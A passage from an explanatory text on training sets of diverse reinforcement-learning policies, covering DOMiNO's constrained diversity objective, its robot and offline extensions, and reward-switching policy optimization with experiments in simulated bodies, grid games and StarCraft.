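$$b_i(s,a)=\left(1-\left(\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right)\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j)$$

which is the first bonus times a factor that depends on the distance. With ℓ0 = 1, the factor is 0.875 at a distance of 0.5, so the policies still push each other apart at nearly full strength. At a distance of 1 the factor is 0, and the policy has only the task reward left to pursue. At 1.2 the factor is −0.728, which means that the policy now earns more by becoming more like its neighbor.

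Zahavy and colleagues chose the coefficients 0.5 and 0.2 only so that they cancel in the derivative. They also tried other powers for the two forces and found little effect on the final reward or diversity, although some combinations took longer to converge.

### The training loop

The standard way to handle a constraint is to move it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier μ_i ≥ 0 for each policy:

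$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \min_{\mu_i\ge 0}\ \ \text{Diversity}+\mu_i\,\bigl(v(\pi_i)-\alpha v^{*}\bigr)$$

The minimization raises the weight below the floor, where the expression in brackets is negative, and lowers it above the floor, where the expression is positive. For a given μ_i, the policy trains on the reward b + μ_i·r.

A very large μ_i makes the total reward very large and can destabilize training. DOMiNO therefore divides the total reward by 1 + μ_i, which gives the task reward a weight g_i = μ_i/(1 + μ_i) and the bonus a weight 1 − g_i. The code computes g_i by passing an unrestricted number through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each g_i starts at 0.5.

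All the policies share one network, which receives a latent code z, as in SMERL. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a code z at random, run one episode with it and store the result.
2. Update two running averages for that policy, one of its reward and one of its features.
3. Find the policy's nearest neighbor from the feature averages and compute the bonus for every stored step.
4. Estimate, for the task reward and the bonus separately, how much better each action turned out than expected. Combine the two estimates with weights g and 1 − g, and update the policy.
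5. Raise g if the policy's average reward is below α times that of the first policy, and lower it otherwise.

For example, if the first policy averages 0.95 per step and α is 0.9, the floor is 0.855. A policy that averages 0.80 gets a larger g, which shifts its training back toward the task. Once it averages 0.90, its g falls and the bonus counts for more.

The estimates in step 4 come from two outputs of the network, called value heads, one of which predicts future task reward and the other future bonus. Zahavy and colleagues found two heads more stable than a single head predicting the weighted sum, because reward and bonus can have very different scales. In the main experiments, the running average of reward in step 2 keeps 90 percent of its old value at each update, and the running average of features keeps 99 percent. The constraint therefore responds quickly to a drop in reward, while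 the target for the bonus changes slowly.

The floor rises as the first policy improves. Zahavy and colleagues also tried using the best return among all the policies and saw roughly the same results. Braun and colleagues, who tested DOMiNO on robot tasks, found that the choice of estimate matters more there. They use the highest return that any policy has reached during training, so the floor never drops. Without this change, both return and diversity fell. Starting with a high value also hurt. They suggest that a gradually rising floor gives the policies time to spread out before the task reward dominates.

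### Why a fixed weight can't replace the multiplier

The value of μ_i that training finds would not necessarily work as a fixed weight from the start. Zahavy and colleagues call the assumption that it would the scalarization fallacy, a name they take from Szepesvári (2020). *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state counterexample.

An agent starts on the left with some probability, here 0.75, and otherwise on the right. Only the first step counts. On the left it can stay, for a reward of 0, or move right, and on the right it can only stay. There are two rewards, one to maximize and one whose average must be at least 0. Moving right earns +1 of the first and −1 of the second, while starting on the right earns +1 of both. If the agent moves right with probability q, the first reward averages 0.25 + 0.75q and the second 0.25 − 0.75q. The constraint therefore limits q to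 at most 1/3, and 1/3 is the best choice.

Suppose we add the second reward to the first with a fixed weight μ. For any μ below 1, the sum is largest at q = 1, which violates the constraint. For any μ above 1, it is largest at q = 0, which gives up some of the first reward unnecessarily. At μ = 1, the correct multiplier, every q gives the same sum of 0.5, so a solver may return q = 1 just as well as q = 1/3.

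Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected result. But a player who always chooses rock will lose once the opponent reacts. In the constrained problem, the multiplier must also be able to change in response, because that change makes q = 1 a bad choice.

The best policy in the example has to act randomly, and the best q depends on where the agent is likely to start. In contrast, with a single ordinary reward, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Shakerinava et al. (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, likewise conclude that optimal policies under constraints lose many of the desirable properties they have with a single reward.

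A weighted sum of return and diversity works even less well when the goal is to maximize distance. Imagine a figure that can stand on two legs or lift one, and let x be the share of time it spends with a leg lifted. Its return is 1 − x, and its diversity relative to a policy that never lifts a leg is ½x². With α = 0.9, x can be at most 0.1, so 0.1 is the best choice. If we weight the return by g and the diversity by 1 − g, the sum is convex in x, so its maximum is always at x = 0 or x = 1. The maximum switches from one end to the other at g = 1/3, where both ends score 0.333 and x = 0.1 scores 0.303. In Szepesvári's example the right answer at least tied with the wrong ones, but here it scores below at least one of the ends at every weight.

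### Where the guarantee ends

For ordinary rewards, both the objective and the constraint are linear in the occupancy measure, so the best value of the problem with multipliers equals the best value of the constrained problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites this result, known as a zero duality gap, as the reason the multiplier method finds the optimal policy with unlimited data.

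In the lifted-leg example, the best diversity under the constraint is ½ · 0.1² = 0.005, but the problem with multipliers has a value of 0.05, a tenfold gap. The larger value comes from switching between x = 0 and x = 1, and x = 1 breaks the constraint.

Zahavy and colleagues start from a related theorem about convex objectives, which are bowl-shaped functions with no false minima. To minimize a convex function of the occupancy measure, we can repeatedly compute its gradient, give the negative gradient to a reinforcement learning algorithm as a reward, and average the occupancy measures of the resulting policies. The average converges to the best solution. This covers imitation, for example, where the aim is to bring a policy's expected features as close as possible to an expert's. DOMiNO uses the same procedure to push features apart, which means maximizing a convex function, and the theorem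 doesn't cover maximization. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that methods designed for convex problems also work well for training neural networks, a non-convex problem. They rely on experiments to show that their approach works.

It often does, perhaps because DOMiNO treats the averages ψ as fixed at any given moment instead of maximizing the squared distance directly. The bonus is then an ordinary reward. When x is 0.1 in the example, the bonus is 0.1 per unit of x, and a multiplier of 0.1 cancels it, so raising or lowering x makes no difference to the combined reward. Training is not guaranteed to reach this balance or stay there, because a small increase in x also increases the bonus for raising it further, and the multiplier has to pull the policy back in time.

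### How well the two settings control the result

Most of the experiments use the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies, especially its walker.stand task. The ten ways of standing described earlier came from this task, with the first bonus and α = 0.9. Zahavy and colleagues show similar sets for walking and for a simulated dog, one of the suite's harder bodies, with 38 action dimensions and 223 measurements. These comparisons rely on pictures and videos of the gaits.

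The plots show each set's return against its diversity score, with five seeds per setting. With the first bonus, sets of different sizes earned about the same return at the same α, so the constraint worked regardless of set size. Lowering α made the sets more diverse. Larger sets scored lower on diversity, as expected, because more policies share the same space and the score counts only the nearest neighbor.

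With the second bonus, Zahavy and colleagues varied α and ℓ0 together for sets of ten policies. The results formed a fairly regular grid, with α controlling the return and ℓ0 the diversity. This is the best evidence that the two settings work as intended, at least on this task. A user can ask for policies that reach 80 percent of the best return and lie a certain distance apart, and get roughly that.

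They also tried adding the second bonus to the task reward without a constraint. The distances still settled near ℓ0, since the bonus is zero there. But when ℓ0 was large, sets of ten policies kept their return while larger sets lost reward. The space of good policies has limited room, and without a constraint the extra policies end up outside it.

### The comparison with SMERL

Zahavy and colleagues compared four ways of combining reward and difference on walker.stand, using ten policies and the first bonus each time. The comparison therefore isolates the rule for combining the two and doesn't test SMERL's discriminator. They say they did not attempt a comparison with earlier published methods.

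| Method | Reward that each policy trains on | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|
| DOMiNO | task reward and bonus, with a weight that adapts | α |
| Linear mix | task reward and bonus, with a fixed weight | w |
| SMERL | task reward, plus the bonus when above the floor | α, w |
| Reverse SMERL | bonus, plus the task reward when below the floor | α, w |

As the weight in the linear mix changed, the sets jumped from high return and little diversity to low return and high diversity, with almost nothing between. We would expect this kind of jump from the example of the lifted leg. DOMiNO's results lay along the outer edge of the plot, where no other method had both a higher return and more diversity, and they moved smoothly along it as α changed. SMERL reached this edge only with some settings, and Reverse SMERL also needed careful tuning.

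SMERL's extra setting, the weight w, also had to be retuned when the number of policies changed. The value that worked best for ten policies, w = 0.5, gave no diversity at any other set size, whatever the value of α, because every policy optimized only the task reward. Part of the reason may be that in larger sets each policy's nearest neighbor is closer, which shrinks the bonus relative to the task reward, but that can't explain why smaller sets also failed. DOMiNO adjusts its weights during training and needed no retuning.

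All of this depends on the features. Zahavy and colleagues trained some sets of policies with joint features and others with learned features, taken from the first layers of the agent's own network. They measured the diversity of each set in both feature spaces, over 20 seeds.

| Diversity measured in | Trained to differ in joint features | Trained to differ in learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Joint features | 1.21 ± 0.05 | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
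| Learned features | 2.14 ± 0.09 | 2.35 ± 0.09 |

Each method did best in its own space, but the loss from switching was modest, at 17 percent in one direction and 9 percent in the other. Learned features can therefore work, though this test is easy because the network computes its features from the same joint measurements. Zahavy and colleagues expect raw features to work poorly for camera images, where two pictures can differ in many pixels without differing meaningfully in behavior. They leave larger tests to future work.

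### Adapting to a changed body

To test whether the policies are useful as backups, Zahavy and colleagues trained each method on the standard walking and standing tasks and then changed the simulation in five ways. Four altered the body or its physics. The fifth, modeled on SMERL's motor-failure test, switched off the first two joints for a fixed time every 50 steps.

In each changed environment they ran every policy for 10 episodes, picked the one with the highest return, and ran it for another 40. Only the last 40 count, so a lucky trial can't inflate the result, as it could in SMERL's table, which reports the best of five policies. They averaged the results over 20 training seeds and divided by the return of a single policy trained on reward alone.

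For small changes, DOMiNO did about as well as the single policy. For large changes, it earned 1.5 to 2 times as much, but a figure that earns twice a very low return may still barely walk. Zahavy and colleagues also report absolute returns, which fell for every method as the changes grew, though DOMiNO's fell more slowly.

Zahavy and colleagues also trained ten policies on the task reward alone, to check whether simply having ten policies to choose from would help. These did no better than the single policy. They infer from the returns that training on reward alone finds the same policy ten times.

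SMERL did less well than DOMiNO in the main comparison, partly because of how they chose its weight. They set every method's weight by its results on the unchanged task, which gave SMERL w = 0.5. With w = 1, SMERL adapted about as well as DOMiNO, and the two were the best methods overall. Both beat the linear mix at many of the weights tested. The multiplier's advantage over SMERL's switch is therefore mostly that it has one fewer setting to get wrong. That can matter a great deal in practice, because a designer who doesn't know in advance how the world will change cannot tune w on the changed world.

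The trials also take time, since trying each of ten policies for ten episodes means 100 episodes before the agent can settle on one. Zahavy and colleagues found that about 30 episodes in total, or three per policy, were enough to beat the single policy, and that more trials brought little further improvement.

In a different simulator, they trained a two-legged walker on flat ground, then changed either the proportions of its legs or the terrain. Performance declined gradually as the legs became more deformed, and more slowly for DOMiNO. Changes in terrain had a more abrupt effect. The diverse set helped with stumps and pits, though its performance still dropped sharply. It made no difference on stairs, perhaps because none of the gaits learned on flat ground could climb steps.

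### Policies at the edge of the constraint

Lowering α can't reduce the greatest possible diversity, but Zahavy and colleagues found that it did not always increase the measured diversity on the walking task.

They offer two explanations. The first is that the multiplier keeps lowering the weight on reward until a policy just meets the constraint, so policies end up with returns of almost exactly α times v*, even when a better policy would be equally different. Lowering the floor enlarges the set of policies above it, but not necessarily the set of policies exactly on it. The second is that the tasks at lower α may be harder to vary. At α = 0.9 the figure has to walk well, which it can do in several steady ways. At α = 0.5 it ends up "half walking", which may be less stable and allow fewer distinct ways of moving.

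Both explanations imply that the drop is a failure of the search, since the diverse walkers found at α = 0.9 also satisfy the constraint at α = 0.5. They also imply that α works more like a target than a floor, so a user who sets it to 0.9 will usually get policies that give up the full 10 percent of reward, whether or not this makes them usefully different.

### Robots with several rewards

A real robot's reward usually adds up several terms, so with only a single floor on total reward, a policy could neglect a term that protects the hardware and make up the loss on others. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (Cheng, Vlastelica et al., 2023) gives each group of rewards its own optimality ratio. Its method, DOMiNiC, trains a four-legged robot called Solo12 to reach a target on the far side of a box.

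They used three groups. The task reward covers reaching the target with the right orientation. The regularizer penalizes jerky commands, large motor forces, and contact with anything but the feet. The style reward encourages habits such as facing the target, which the robot doesn't need for the task. Each policy has a weight g for each group, and the bonus gets whatever the largest of these weights leaves over:

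$$\text{advantage}=\Bigl(1-\max_{k}\,g_k\Bigr)\,a_{\text{bonus}}+\sum_{k}g_k\,a_k$$

Here a_k is the estimate of how much better than expected an action was for reward group k, and a_bonus is the same estimate for the bonus. If a policy violates even one constraint badly, that constraint's weight approaches 1 and the bonus almost disappears, however well the policy does on the others. For the first 800 of 2,000 iterations, all the policies train on the task rewards alone so that they can reach the target before they start to differ.

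With ratios of 0.9 for the task, 0.8 for the regularizer and 0.7 for style, and the robot's direction of movement as the feature, some policies in simulation jumped onto the box and others walked around it. With a small ℓ0, they all took the shortest path, over the top. The setting for distance in feature space therefore controlled a difference that a user would recognize, mainly because Cheng and colleagues chose a feature that describes the route. They used velocity and joint angles as features when they wanted varied postures.

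They tested all combinations of three values for each ratio and four for ℓ0. Looser ratios gave more diversity, but the three ratios were not independent. When the task and regularizer constraints were tight, the policies earned more style reward than the style ratio required. The regularizer was the hardest to hold at a chosen level. They suspect this is because it multiplies several terms, so one low term lowers the whole product.

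On the real robot, the policies got past a box 18 centimeters high by jumping onto it or walking around it on either side. A motion-capture system tracked the robot, and the box's position was known, so the experiment tested movement but not perception.

### Learning differences from recorded data

DOMiNO needs millions of steps of new practice. In *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints*, Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues (2023) look for diverse policies in recorded data, with no new trials and no reward signal. They use a large collection of mixed behavior and a small collection of states visited by an expert. Each policy's distribution of states must stay within a set Kullback-Leibler divergence of the expert's, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

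The method keeps DOMiNO's multipliers but uses a discriminator for the bonus, as SMERL does. It evaluates a new policy without running it by reweighting the recorded steps, counting a step more if the new policy would take it more often. Because the method constrains states rather than reward, it rules out policies that solve the task equally well but pass through places the expert never visited, so it can find only variations that stay fairly close to the expert.

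Training a discriminator on fixed data turned out to be unstable, so *Dual-Force* (Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius, 2025) replaced it with DOMiNO's second bonus. That bonus needs only the average features, which can also be computed by reweighting the data. *Dual-Force* also conditions the policy on a compressed description of the reward it was trained on, so every reward encountered during training remains available as a separate skill and the designer doesn't have to fix the number of skills in advance.

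They tested their method on simulated tasks for Solo12. In the first, the expert walked at medium height, and the learned policies formed three clear clusters of low, medium and high walking. In the second, the robot had to reach a point behind a box. When a fence blocked the left or right side, several of the learned policies did better than the policy trained only to imitate the expert. When both sides were blocked, the best learned policies did about as well as the imitation policy.

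Kolev and colleagues took their recorded data from checkpoints of DOMiNiC because it would supply diverse behavior, and in the box task the expert itself used all three routes. Their experiments therefore show only that the method can separate and recover differences already present in the data. Kolev and colleagues also report only skills that reach at least 50 percent of the expert's return, a much looser standard than α = 0.9. Applying that cutoff requires a reward signal.

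### When the policies can't find another way

DOMiNO's best results come from walking and standing, where a small change to a gait usually gives another workable gait. Its results are weaker on tasks that involve touching objects. In Braun and colleagues' tests, a robot arm could press a button with any of several parts, but within one training run, all of DOMiNO's policies often used the same part. The part varied from run to run, so other solutions were possible, but once training had settled on one, the bonus only produced variations on it. In the maze, most of DOMiNO's policies took the safe route around the obstacles. Braun and colleagues' own method, which searches over whole movements first, reached about 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest competing method.

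They also greatly increased the penalty for collisions on the button task, as an engineer might do by mistake. DOMiNO's policies then learned to avoid touching anything, and their returns fell to nearly zero. The constraint could not have prevented this if the first policy failed in the same way, because it only requires the other policies to earn 90 percent of the first policy's return. The policies that started from recorded movements lost some return but still pressed the button.

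## Reward-switching policy optimization: requiring difference first, then maximizing reward

In reward-switching policy optimization (RSPO), Zhou and colleagues train policies one after another and count the task reward only for attempts that differ enough from what the earlier policies would have done. A bad first policy does less harm in this method, because the next one has to behave differently.

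### Earlier ways of pushing a new policy away

Zhang, Yu and Turk (2019), in *Learning Novel Policies For Tasks*, train one autoencoder for each finished policy. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs sequences of states badly when they are unlike its training data, so a large error indicates new behavior and gives a higher novelty reward. To avoid choosing a bonus weight, they compute one gradient for the task reward and one for the novelty reward. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy would most increase that reward, and they move the policy in the direction halfway between the two.

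When the two gradients conflict, Zhang and colleagues remove from the task gradient the part that works against novelty. With a task gradient of (1, 0) and a novelty gradient of (−0.6, 0.8), the update is (0.64, 0.48). This update still improves task performance, though more slowly, and leaves novelty unchanged.

In a maze with four arms, each leading to a goal, this method found all four routes in each of five trials. Plain restarts of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm it builds on, found 1.4 on average. In another maze, where heading for the goal leads into a wall, at least one of four policies got out in four of five trials, compared with one of five for plain PPO. The method has trouble when two good routes begin the same way, because the novelty reward discourages the shared beginning.

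Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, use a bonus weight and maximize v(π) + w · D, where D is the distance to the most similar reference policy. Their distance is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

$$D=K_{\text{new,new}}+K_{\text{ref,ref}}-2K_{\text{new,ref}}$$

Each K is the average similarity between two trajectories, and its subscript shows whether each comes from the new policy or the reference policy. The similarity is 1 for identical trajectories and close to 0 for very different ones. If each policy always repeats one trajectory, D is 0 when the two trajectories are identical and nearly 2 when they are very different.

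Four policies trained this way reached all four goals in a flat test world, as did ten plain restarts. On a course with a pit in the middle, the method found both ways around, while the restarts found only one. Masood and Doshi-Velez also learned four treatment policies for low blood pressure from the records of 9,860 intensive-care stays. They estimated these policies' value at about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for the clinicians' decisions. The estimate comes from reweighting recorded treatments, so it shows only that the four policies are worth a doctor's attention.

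Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020) use a novelty threshold in *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization*. They argue that constant pressure toward novelty slows learning, because a new policy starts out random, and so unlike any good policy, and must become more like good policies to improve. They therefore maximize only the task reward and end an episode early if the policy's actions stay too close to those a reference policy would choose in the same states. The check uses a running average. It can start after about 20 steps, because different solutions may begin alike.

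On a simulated one-legged hopper, policies trained with reward-switching policy optimization averaged a return of 2,536, against 1,292 for plain PPO. Most of the plain PPO agents had learned to jump as far as possible and then fall over, and the threshold kept later policies from doing the same. On a walker the gain was small (2,282 against 2,196), and higher thresholds lowered the return. Ending an episode penalizes an agent only if the remaining steps would have earned reward. Where every step has a negative reward, as in a race to a goal, an agent could gain by imitating a reference policy so that its episode ends early.

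### The filter

RSPO judges whole trajectories. For each reference policy π_j, it computes the negative log-likelihood of the trajectory τ:

$$\text{NLL}(\tau;\pi_j)=-\sum_t \log \pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)$$

This sum is large when π_j would have been unlikely to choose those actions in those states. The filter accepts a trajectory only if the sum reaches the novelty threshold for every reference policy. Let m_j(τ) be 1 if the sum for π_j reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and let m(τ) be the product of the m_j(τ). The filtered objective is the average of m(τ) times the return, so rejected trajectories contribute zero.

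Suppose a reference policy chooses among five actions at each of ten steps. It takes the most likely action with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.025. The most likely action adds 0.11 to the sum, and any other adds 3.69. A trajectory that takes the most likely action at every step scores 1.05, and one that takes other actions at five steps scores 18.97.

A threshold that suits this reference policy may be wrong for a more hesitant one, so Zhou and colleagues set a separate threshold for each:

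$$\delta_j=c\cdot D(\pi_{\text{random}},\pi_j)$$

where D is the average negative log-likelihood, under π_j, of trajectories from a policy that acts at random. In the example a random policy scores 29.7. With c = 0.6, the value they used in two cooperative games, the threshold is 17.8, and a trajectory has to depart from the favorites at least five times in ten.

The coefficient c still needs tuning for each task, and ranged from 0.3 on one StarCraft map to 1.1 for a simulated cheetah. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting at 1 and watching the share of accepted trajectories, which should drop early in training and then climb smoothly back to 100 percent. If the filter accepts everything from the start, the new policy may end up like the old one.

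### Why cross-entropy and not KL divergence

The average negative log-likelihood of one policy's trajectories under another is their cross-entropy. A more obvious choice would have been the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which differs by one term:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\Bigl[-\sum_t\log\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr]}_{\text{cross-entropy}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\Bigl[-\sum_t\log\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr]}_{\text{entropy of }\pi_i}$$

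A new policy can increase the KL divergence by lowering its entropy, that is, by making its choices less random. This is usually a bad idea in reinforcement learning, because a policy has to vary its actions to discover better ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore drop the entropy term.

The drawback is that cross-entropy is not a true distance, because a policy's cross-entropy with itself is its own entropy, which is above zero for any policy with some randomness. Suppose the reference policy in the example takes its most likely action with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Over ten steps, an exact copy scores 12.3 on average. A uniformly random policy scores 19.4, so c = 0.6 gives a threshold of 11.7, and the copy passes more often than not. The filter therefore works only if the reference policies have become fairly deterministic by the end of training.

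It also gives every unlikely action the same credit, whether the agent turns toward another goal or takes a pointless step sideways. An agent with time to spare can earn credit for unlikely actions without changing its plan.

### The switch and its two bonuses

A filter on its own wastes data. If it rejects most of a batch, the policy has little to learn from, and training may stall. The switch gives rejected trajectories a different reward:

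$$r_{\text{RSPO}}(s_t,a_t)=m(\tau)\,r(s_t,a_t)+w\sum_j\bigl(1-m_j(\tau)\bigr)\,b_j(s_t,a_t)$$

An accepted trajectory earns only the task reward. A rejected one loses its task reward at every step and instead earns a bonus b_j for each reference policy it resembles too closely. Requiring difference first reverses the order in SMERL, where the agent must score well before it earns a diversity bonus.

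The first bonus is −log π_j(a | s), the same quantity that the filter adds up, so it leads the policy directly toward acceptance. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may favor changes of action that nobody could see. Their second bonus looks for unfamiliar rewards. After training each reference policy, they fit a network f_j to predict the task reward at each state-action pair that the policy visits, and then pay the squared prediction error:

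$$b_j(s,a)=\bigl(f_j(s,a)-r(s,a)\bigr)^2$$

The prediction is poor where the reference policy rarely went, so the bonus draws the new policy there. The bonus ignores the sign of the prediction error, so an unexpected penalty increases it as much as an equally unexpected reward.

The switch can also make training unstable because, with many reference policies, different trajectories fail different tests and the size of the bonus fluctuates. For runs of ten or more policies, Zhou and colleagues replace the 0 or 1 in the bonus term with its average over the batch.

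Waiting for complete trajectories also makes updates resource-intensive. *Diversity for Contingency* (2023), which reviews methods of this kind, lists such updates among their drawbacks, along with extra novelty detectors and the need to balance several rewards.

### Does the filter solve the constrained problem?

Zhou and colleagues claim that maximizing the filtered return is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem with a stricter measure of difference. It uses the lowest negative log-likelihood of any trajectory the new policy can produce, instead of the average.

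The proof compares policies that sometimes fail the test with policies that never do. A policy that sometimes fails loses the reward from those attempts, so if some policy that never fails earns the best possible return, one that sometimes fails must earn less. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the task has several equally good global optima that all differ from each other by at least δ. It also assumes a fixed episode length and rewards that are never negative.

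The method is meant for alternatives that are not equally good, and for those the equivalence between the filtered objective and the strict constraint can fail. Suppose the reference policy earns 10. Policy C always behaves differently and earns 6. Policy B also earns 10, but on 20 percent of attempts the terrain forces it to make the reference policy's moves, so the filter rejects those attempts. The strict constraint rules out B, so the correct answer is C. But the filtered objective ranks B higher, with a score of 0.8 × 10 = 8 against 6 for C.

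The assumption about negative rewards matters because a rejected trajectory scores zero, which is better than a loss. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding a large constant to every reward removes the problem without changing which policies are optimal. It would also help with B and C. If every attempt earned an extra 100, B would score 0.8 × 110 = 88 and C would score 106. But this depends on episodes having a fixed length, and one of the games below ends as soon as the players stop cooperating. A constant added at every step would reward them for keeping the game going.

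For the version with the switch, the proof also requires the bonus weight to be small enough. The upper limit on the weight depends on the gap between the best return and the highest filtered return of any policy that breaks the constraint. If policies can act randomly, this gap is zero, because a policy can break the constraint so rarely that it scores almost as well as one that never does. Restricting the proof to deterministic policies fixes this, since a finite problem has finitely many of them. But the limit still depends on a gap that nobody can measure in practice.

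Zhou and colleagues also note that the constrained problem doesn't guarantee that each new policy is a local optimum of the task, which is what they want. Suppose return has a single peak, at the reference policy. The constraint excludes every policy within a distance δ of the peak, so the best remaining policy lies on the edge of the excluded region, where return is lower. It isn't a distinct strategy, because further training without the constraint would bring it back to the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues say that a well-chosen δ often avoids this problem. One could check by continuing to train each policy on the task reward alone and seeing whether it returns to the reference policy.

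Such a check would be useful for their results on simulated bodies. The fifth hopper policy had an average return of 841, against 1,741 for the first, and the fifth cheetah policy had 1,194, against 2,343 for the first, although the measured diversity of the sets roughly matched or exceeded that of every rival method. The later policies may be slower but separate gaits, or they may be compromises that barely satisfy the constraint, and we can't tell which from the returns.

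### Four goals of different sizes

The first test is a flat world in which an agent starts at the center and earns a reward for touching one of four landmarks, which ends the episode. The landmarks stay in place in the easy version and move to random positions each episode in the medium version. In the hard version, they also differ in size and reward. The largest is twice the normal size and gives a reward of 1, while the normal, half-size and quarter-size landmarks give 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. To get the highest reward, which is only slightly larger than the others, the agent has to reach the smallest landmark.

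RSPO found all four solutions within four iterations in all three versions, over five random seeds, even with the bonuses switched off. Masood and Doshi-Velez's method found all four in four of five runs in the easy version but did no better than plain restarts in the other two versions. In the hard version, RSPO was the only method that learned to reach the smallest landmark.

Zhou and colleagues also tried RSPO without the filter, adding the cross-entropy to the return as a permanent bonus. In the hard version of the task, this variant got only as far as the second-largest landmark, so the filter seems to account for most of RSPO's success there. The filter probably suits this task because, once the policy for the largest landmark becomes a reference policy, heading for that landmark earns no reward and the remaining rewards are easier to detect.

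PGA-MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that combines MAP-Elites with gradient-based training, did much worse. It found an average of 1.6 solutions in the medium version and 1.2 in the hard one, even though Zhou and colleagues gave it the identity of the landmark nearest to each policy. They observed that it stored many policies that were not yet fully trained.

### Monster-Hunt

The harder tests are two games from *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021). In Monster-Hunt, two agents share a 5 × 5 grid with a monster and two apples for 50 steps. The monster always moves one step toward the nearer agent. If both agents meet it at the same time, each earns 5. An agent that meets it alone loses 2. An apple is worth 2 in the main text of the RSPO paper and 1 in its appendix.

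An agent that meets the monster earns 5p − 2(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that its partner is there too. This is positive only if p is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. Two untrained agents wandering over 25 squares are rarely on the same one, so they learn early to avoid the monster and collect apples. Once both do so, neither gains by hunting alone, and the pair is stuck in an equilibrium.

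Zhou and colleagues ran RSPO for 20 iterations with both bonuses and sorted the results into four types:

- In the *apple* strategy, the agents avoid the monster and eat apples.
- In the *corner* strategy, both agents go to the same corner and wait for the monster to come to them.
- The *edge* strategy is the same, except that they wait at a square along the side of the grid.
- In the *chase* strategy, the agents move together and hunt the monster. This earns the most.

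The monster walks toward the agents, so two agents waiting on one square will catch it together. Chasing it is better because it shortens the time between catches.

RSPO found all four types. Three other methods found only the apple strategy: plain restarts, Masood and Doshi-Velez's method, and random network distillation, which rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states. Reward randomization, the method the games were built for, trains agents on copies of the game with altered payoffs and then returns them to the original. It never found the edge strategy. According to the paper that introduced it, results with one promising set of payoffs also depended on the random seed, with some pairs hunting together and others going to a corner and waiting.

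RSPO needed both parts of the switch to find the full range of strategies. Without the bonuses, the share of accepted trajectories stayed low throughout the second policy's training, which suggests that the agents kept pursuing apples. With only the bonus for unlikely actions, RSPO did not find the chase strategy. The grid has 16 squares along its border, and waiting at each requires different actions, so a search that looks only at actions can spend many iterations moving from one waiting place to the next. The prediction-error bonus steers the search toward places and rewards that the earlier policies did not experience.

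### Escalation and the objection to a reward floor

In Escalation, two agents on the same kind of grid each earn 1 when they step onto a light together. The light then moves to a neighboring square, and the game continues if both follow it. If only one follows, that agent loses 0.9 times L, where L is the number of steps they have already shared, so after ten shared steps the loss is 9. Each value of L gives an equilibrium in which both agents follow the light for L steps and then stop together, and the best equilibrium is never to stop.

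Over three seeds, RSPO learned to cooperate continuously in its second iteration. Plain restarts, Masood and Doshi-Velez's method and random network distillation found no cooperative equilibrium. In ten iterations, RSPO found an average of 7.7 different equilibria. PGA-MAP-Elites found 10, but only because, unlike RSPO, it was set up to sort policies by the number of shared steps, which distinguishes the equilibria.

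Zhou and colleagues object to reward constraints because rewards can differ greatly between equilibria, as they do in Escalation. The equilibrium with L = 10 gives each agent a reward of 10, while the best one gives close to 50, the maximum episode length. With α = 0.9, a constrained search would discard every equilibrium with L below about 45. Training an agent to cope with unfamiliar partners requires those equilibria too, because some partners may stop cooperating early.

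Zhou and colleagues also ran SMERL on these games, and its policies were all identical and uncooperative. SMERL never reached the score at which its bonus starts, so this result is weaker evidence against reward floors than it looks.

### StarCraft

The last test used two small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with each unit acting as a separate agent. On the easy map, two marines, which shoot from a distance, fight one enemy that can only attack up close. On the hard map, two colossi, large walkers that can step over cliffs, fight 64 small enemies.

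On the hard map, RSPO produced six winning strategies in six iterations. In one, both colossi stand together on the left and fire at approaching enemies. In another, one colossus blocks a mountain pass and draws the attack while the other shoots from behind it. In a third, a colossus walks along the cliff so that the enemies have to run around to reach it. The median winning rate was 98.4 percent, compared with 100 percent for the best published result, so finding the extra strategies lowered the winning rate only slightly on this map.

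To compare methods, Zhou and colleagues watched recordings and counted how many of four policies looked different.

| Method | Easy map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|
| RSPO | 4 | 4 |
| Trajectory diversity, a method for cooperative games | 1 | 3 |
| Four policies trained together with the cross-entropy bonus | 3 | 2 |
| Masood and Doshi-Velez | 2 | 2 |
| Plain restarts | 2 | 2 |

Counting strategies by eye depends on who counts and what they consider a strategy. Standing on the left and standing on the right are mirror images but count as two. On the hard map, plain restarts have a count of one in the paper's appendix but two in the main comparison. The count also doesn't show failed searches. Zhou and colleagues say that as the list of reference policies grows, an iteration may return to an earlier strategy, and a near-copy adds nothing to the total.

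They defend the method by showing that a standard numerical score does worse. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how differently the policies act in the same states. Plain restarts on the hard map produced policies that looked identical but still scored 0.981, and every other method tested scored 1.000. They suggest this happens because a unit that attacks and then moves looks the same as one that moves and then attacks, yet the two have very different action probabilities at each step.

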